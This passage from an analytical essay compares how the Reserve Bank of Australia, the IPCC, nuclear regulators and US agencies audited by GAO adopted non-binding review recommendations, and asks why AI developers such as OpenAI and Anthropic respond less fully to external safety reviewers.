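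By December 2025, 32 months after the review was published, the bank and the government had "addressed" 41 of its 51 recommendations, or 80%, according to the RBA's *Progress Report on the Review of the Reserve Bank of Australia*. The 41 include two recommendations the government did not adopt and one it changed, according to a footnote. Without those three, the figure is 38, or 75%. Two more were due in 2026. The remaining eight are commitments with no obvious end point, such as better leadership and a more open culture.

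Some of the advice needed new law, including clearer statutory objectives, a legal role in financial stability, and separate boards for interest rates and for running the bank. Parliament passed the law in November 2024 and it took effect in March 2025, almost two years after the review was published. The bank started on the rest without waiting for the law. It created a communications department and a chief operating officer role, and the governor began holding a press conference after each interest rate meeting.

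The three recommendations that were rejected or changed all concerned somebody's power. The reviewers wanted to remove the Treasurer's power to overrule the bank and the bank's power to direct private banks' lending, but both remain. They also wanted an outsider to chair the new governance board, but the governor will chair it for at least the first five years. The government's decision to keep the Treasurer's power is more telling because Chalmers, the Treasurer, had asked for the review and pushed most of it through. Nobody had the authority over him that a minister has to make a bank follow advice.

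Adopting a review's recommendations doesn't make them good, either. Investor Daily's *Government cements RBA overhaul with new rules* (2025) reports that Shane Oliver, chief economist at the investment company AMP, sharply criticised the reforms and doubted they would work.

### The climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science for its member governments. In March 2010, its chair and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. In less than six months, the reviewers made 22 recommendations on matters such as management, transparency and how to describe uncertainty, but did not review the science itself, as the InterAcademy Council's *IAC co-chairs statement IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report* explains.

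The governments moved quickly on the easier parts. At a meeting in October 2010 they agreed to carry out many of the recommendations and sent others to task groups. By late November the panel's chair reported changes on transparency, uncertainty, public communication and the use of sources that had not been peer reviewed, according to the InterAcademy Council's *2010 Annual Report of the IAC Executive Director*. Proposals to change the panel's organisation and management had to wait for a meeting in May 2011. Some advice took longer because the panel had already started its next major assessment.

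The governments could change the IPCC's procedures by agreement, so no new national law appears to have been necessary. The IPCC considered the recommendations at four successive sessions, the last more than a year after the first. The reviewers said they were pleased that the IPCC had adopted "so many" of the recommendations. Their statements don't give a number, so the adoption rate can't be compared with the others.

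The governments took the review seriously. The UK government, for example, had a written reply, *UK response to the recommendations of the Inter-Academy Council review* (2010), ready before the October meeting.

### Nuclear regulators

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a service closer to the councils' peer challenges. At a country's request, it sends experts from other countries to compare the national system of nuclear regulation with the agency's safety standards. A smaller team returns some years later and decides which recommendations to close. The agency also reviews nuclear plants. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews* reports the agency's claim that plant operators had resolved or made satisfactory progress on over 95% of issues by the return visit.

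Britain's full review in October 2019 produced 24 recommendations and 19 suggestions. Seven experts from seven countries returned for a week in January 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds*. They closed 19 of the 24 recommendations (79%). Seven of the 24 concerned the country's main nuclear regulator, and the team closed all seven, according to ONR's *IRRS report highlights progress in nuclear and radiation safety in the UK* (2024). The five still open must therefore have depended on other parts of the system. The government published a reply, according to its *Nuclear and radiological safety* (2024).

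Other countries have responded even more fully. Dawn reports that the returning team found Pakistan had carried out all 13 recommendations from 2014 and adequately addressed 29 of 31 suggestions. In Spain, the returning team was satisfied with the response to all 12 recommendations and 20 suggestions from 2018. But Nuclear Engineering International's *Spain advances nuclear safety framework* reports that the team closed some items on the basis of progress, so some closed items may be unfinished.

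These figures are still more reliable than the councils' 94%, because visiting experts decide them. However, the experts have some reason to be polite, since the host government can choose whether to invite them again.

### A benchmark from audits nobody invited

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies on behalf of Congress. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* gives its mission as supporting Congress and helping to hold the government accountable, so agencies do not invite its audits. But agencies can disagree with its recommendations and decline to carry them out, which makes GAO's record a useful benchmark for non-binding advice.

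Agencies across the government had implemented 77% of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier. The Defense Department had implemented 67%, according to Legis1, and the Energy Department 73%. Rates also vary by subject. By August 2025, agencies had implemented about 84% of the more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations GAO had made since 2010.

The most important recommendations can be implemented much less often than the average. In April 2025, GAO named 30 of its recommendations to the Energy Department as priorities. Legis1 reports that the department had completed five of them at a later count. GAO's priority lists include only recommendations that are still open, so hard ones are naturally overrepresented, but an agency with a respectable 73% overall can evidently leave a lot of important work undone.

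Congress also makes old advice harder to forget by requiring every agency's yearly budget request to list each public recommendation that has stayed open for a year or more. The Department of Health and Human Services' *FY 2025 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report* lists 767 from GAO and the department's own inspectors. It also lists 26 that the department closed without acting, because it disagreed or because they were out of date.

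### Why the percentages don't line up

These rates are higher than METR's at OpenAI (eight out of 17, or 47%), but the difference may not mean that public bodies take advice far better.

| Review | Result | Who judged it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English councils, 2025/26 | 94% of planned actions "progressed" | The councils | About 10 months |
| Bank of England, 2024 | All 12 accepted; number completed unclear | The Bank | 21 months |
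| Reserve Bank of Australia, 2023 | 41 of 51 "addressed"; 38 without those rejected or changed | The bank | 32 months |
| Climate panel, 2010 | "Many" of 22 | The panel and its reviewers | Over a year |
| UK nuclear regulation, 2019 | 19 of 24 closed | Visiting experts | Over 4 years |
| US federal agencies (not invited) | 77% implemented | GAO | 5 years |

A big part of the problem is that the organizations had different amounts of time to act. OpenAI had 14 business days to act on METR's advice, while the American agencies had five years. GAO's own figures have a similar problem. GAO reported that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had implemented only 59% of 122 recommendations by September 2025, but that total includes recent advice the office had barely had time to consider.

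The difficulty of the recommendations matters at least as much. If two bodies each carry out 90% of easy recommendations and 30% of hard ones, we would expect the first, given eight easy and two hard, to adopt 78%, and the second, given two easy and eight hard, to adopt 42%. The second would look about half as willing as the first, though only the recommendations differed. We have no common scale for comparing how hard it is for a council to write a clearer plan, a government to rewrite a central bank's constitution, and OpenAI to repeat a biology test.

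A body that grades itself can count a rejected recommendation as "addressed", as happens in the Australian figures, or count a first step as progress. The figures also omit bodies that avoid reviews altogether, and if the Cardiff interviews are right, these include some of the worst.

We can say with some confidence only that public bodies often carry out most of the non-binding advice they receive, including changes to their structure, and often take years to do so.

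### Where public bodies and AI developers differ

| | Public bodies | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss to rivals from delay** | Little or none | Possibly large; Anthropic and OpenAI tie some safeguards to what competitors do |
| **Secrecy** | Reports mostly public, though the frankest criticism of councils is often spoken | Companies redact trade secrets and dangerous details, sometimes including key evidence |
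| **Duty to reply** | Councils must publish an action plan; US agencies must list old recommendations | None in Anthropic's or OpenAI's published terms |
| **Someone above who follows up** | Ministers, Congress or member governments | A board, and at Anthropic a trust; no legislature that routinely asks |
| **Budget limits** | Tight, especially for councils | Much more money, but scarce computing power and specialist staff |
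| **Speed of change** | Months for procedures, years where advice needs law | Days or weeks for a test or a monitor; new models can soon overtake the fix |

The earlier prediction that public bodies would postpone acting on advice mainly because it was expensive was slightly off. Councils whose progress stalled in 2025/26 most often cited the government's reorganisation of local government, which was taking up their staff and attention. The climate panel postponed some changes because it was in the middle of an assessment. Money clearly matters to councils, but in these cases the public bodies were more often short of people and time. AI developers are short of both too, so this can't explain much of the difference between them and public bodies.

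### Competition, or nobody asking

Differences in oversight, like competition, could explain why developers are slower to make large changes on advice. Nearly every public body in the table has someone above it who can ask what it did about the advice, while most developers have nobody comparable outside the company.

Australia shows how much that can matter. RegTech Analyst's *RBA adopts reforms to boost policy transparency* (2025) describes how the Treasurer commissioned the review and the government answered it, took new law through Parliament, and then told the bank's new board to report on its progress. The December 2025 count of 41 out of 51 comes from one such report. Similarly, in the United States, Congress asked GAO to check on the intelligence director's office. Councils are supposed to be improving themselves, but even they know that a team is coming back. One chief executive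 compared it to tidying a bedroom, saying "If you haven't got a reason to do it, you may not do it".

Competition gives a developer little reason to refuse advice that is easy to follow, so how developers respond to such advice helps to tell the two explanations apart. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to answer its reviewers point by point, and most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored received no points for internal audit. A lack of pressure to respond seems to explain this better than competition does.

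Competition matters when advice would cause delay. Anthropic and OpenAI both explicitly take their rivals' behaviour into account in their own rules. Australia's interest rate board, by contrast, has no competitor that could gain ground while it waits for Parliament.

Neither explanation is enough alone. Thurrock had no commercial rivals, yet it dismissed its critics for years, and central government intervened only after the money was gone. Congress oversees the Energy Department, which still left most of its priority list undone. Another possible explanation is that bodies that ask for a review have mostly decided to change already. The Bank of England's governing body chose to bring in Bernanke, so it would have been odd for the Bank to then reject his advice.

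To settle the question, we would need a public body that competes hard for customers, or a company that faces fierce competition and has to tell a legislature every year what it did about its reviewers' advice. We have neither. Nuclear plant operators come closest to the second case because a regulator backs their peer reviews, but competition between them was weak when that system began.

On the present evidence, competition probably explains most of developers' reluctance to accept long delays, but so much easier advice probably goes unanswered more because nobody asks about it. A legislature could test this without slowing any company down by requiring developers to list every recommendation they have left open for more than a year, as American agencies do. If replies and easy fixes became common while companies still refused delays, both explanations would look right. If little changed,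 a lack of questions was not the main reason the easier advice went unanswered.
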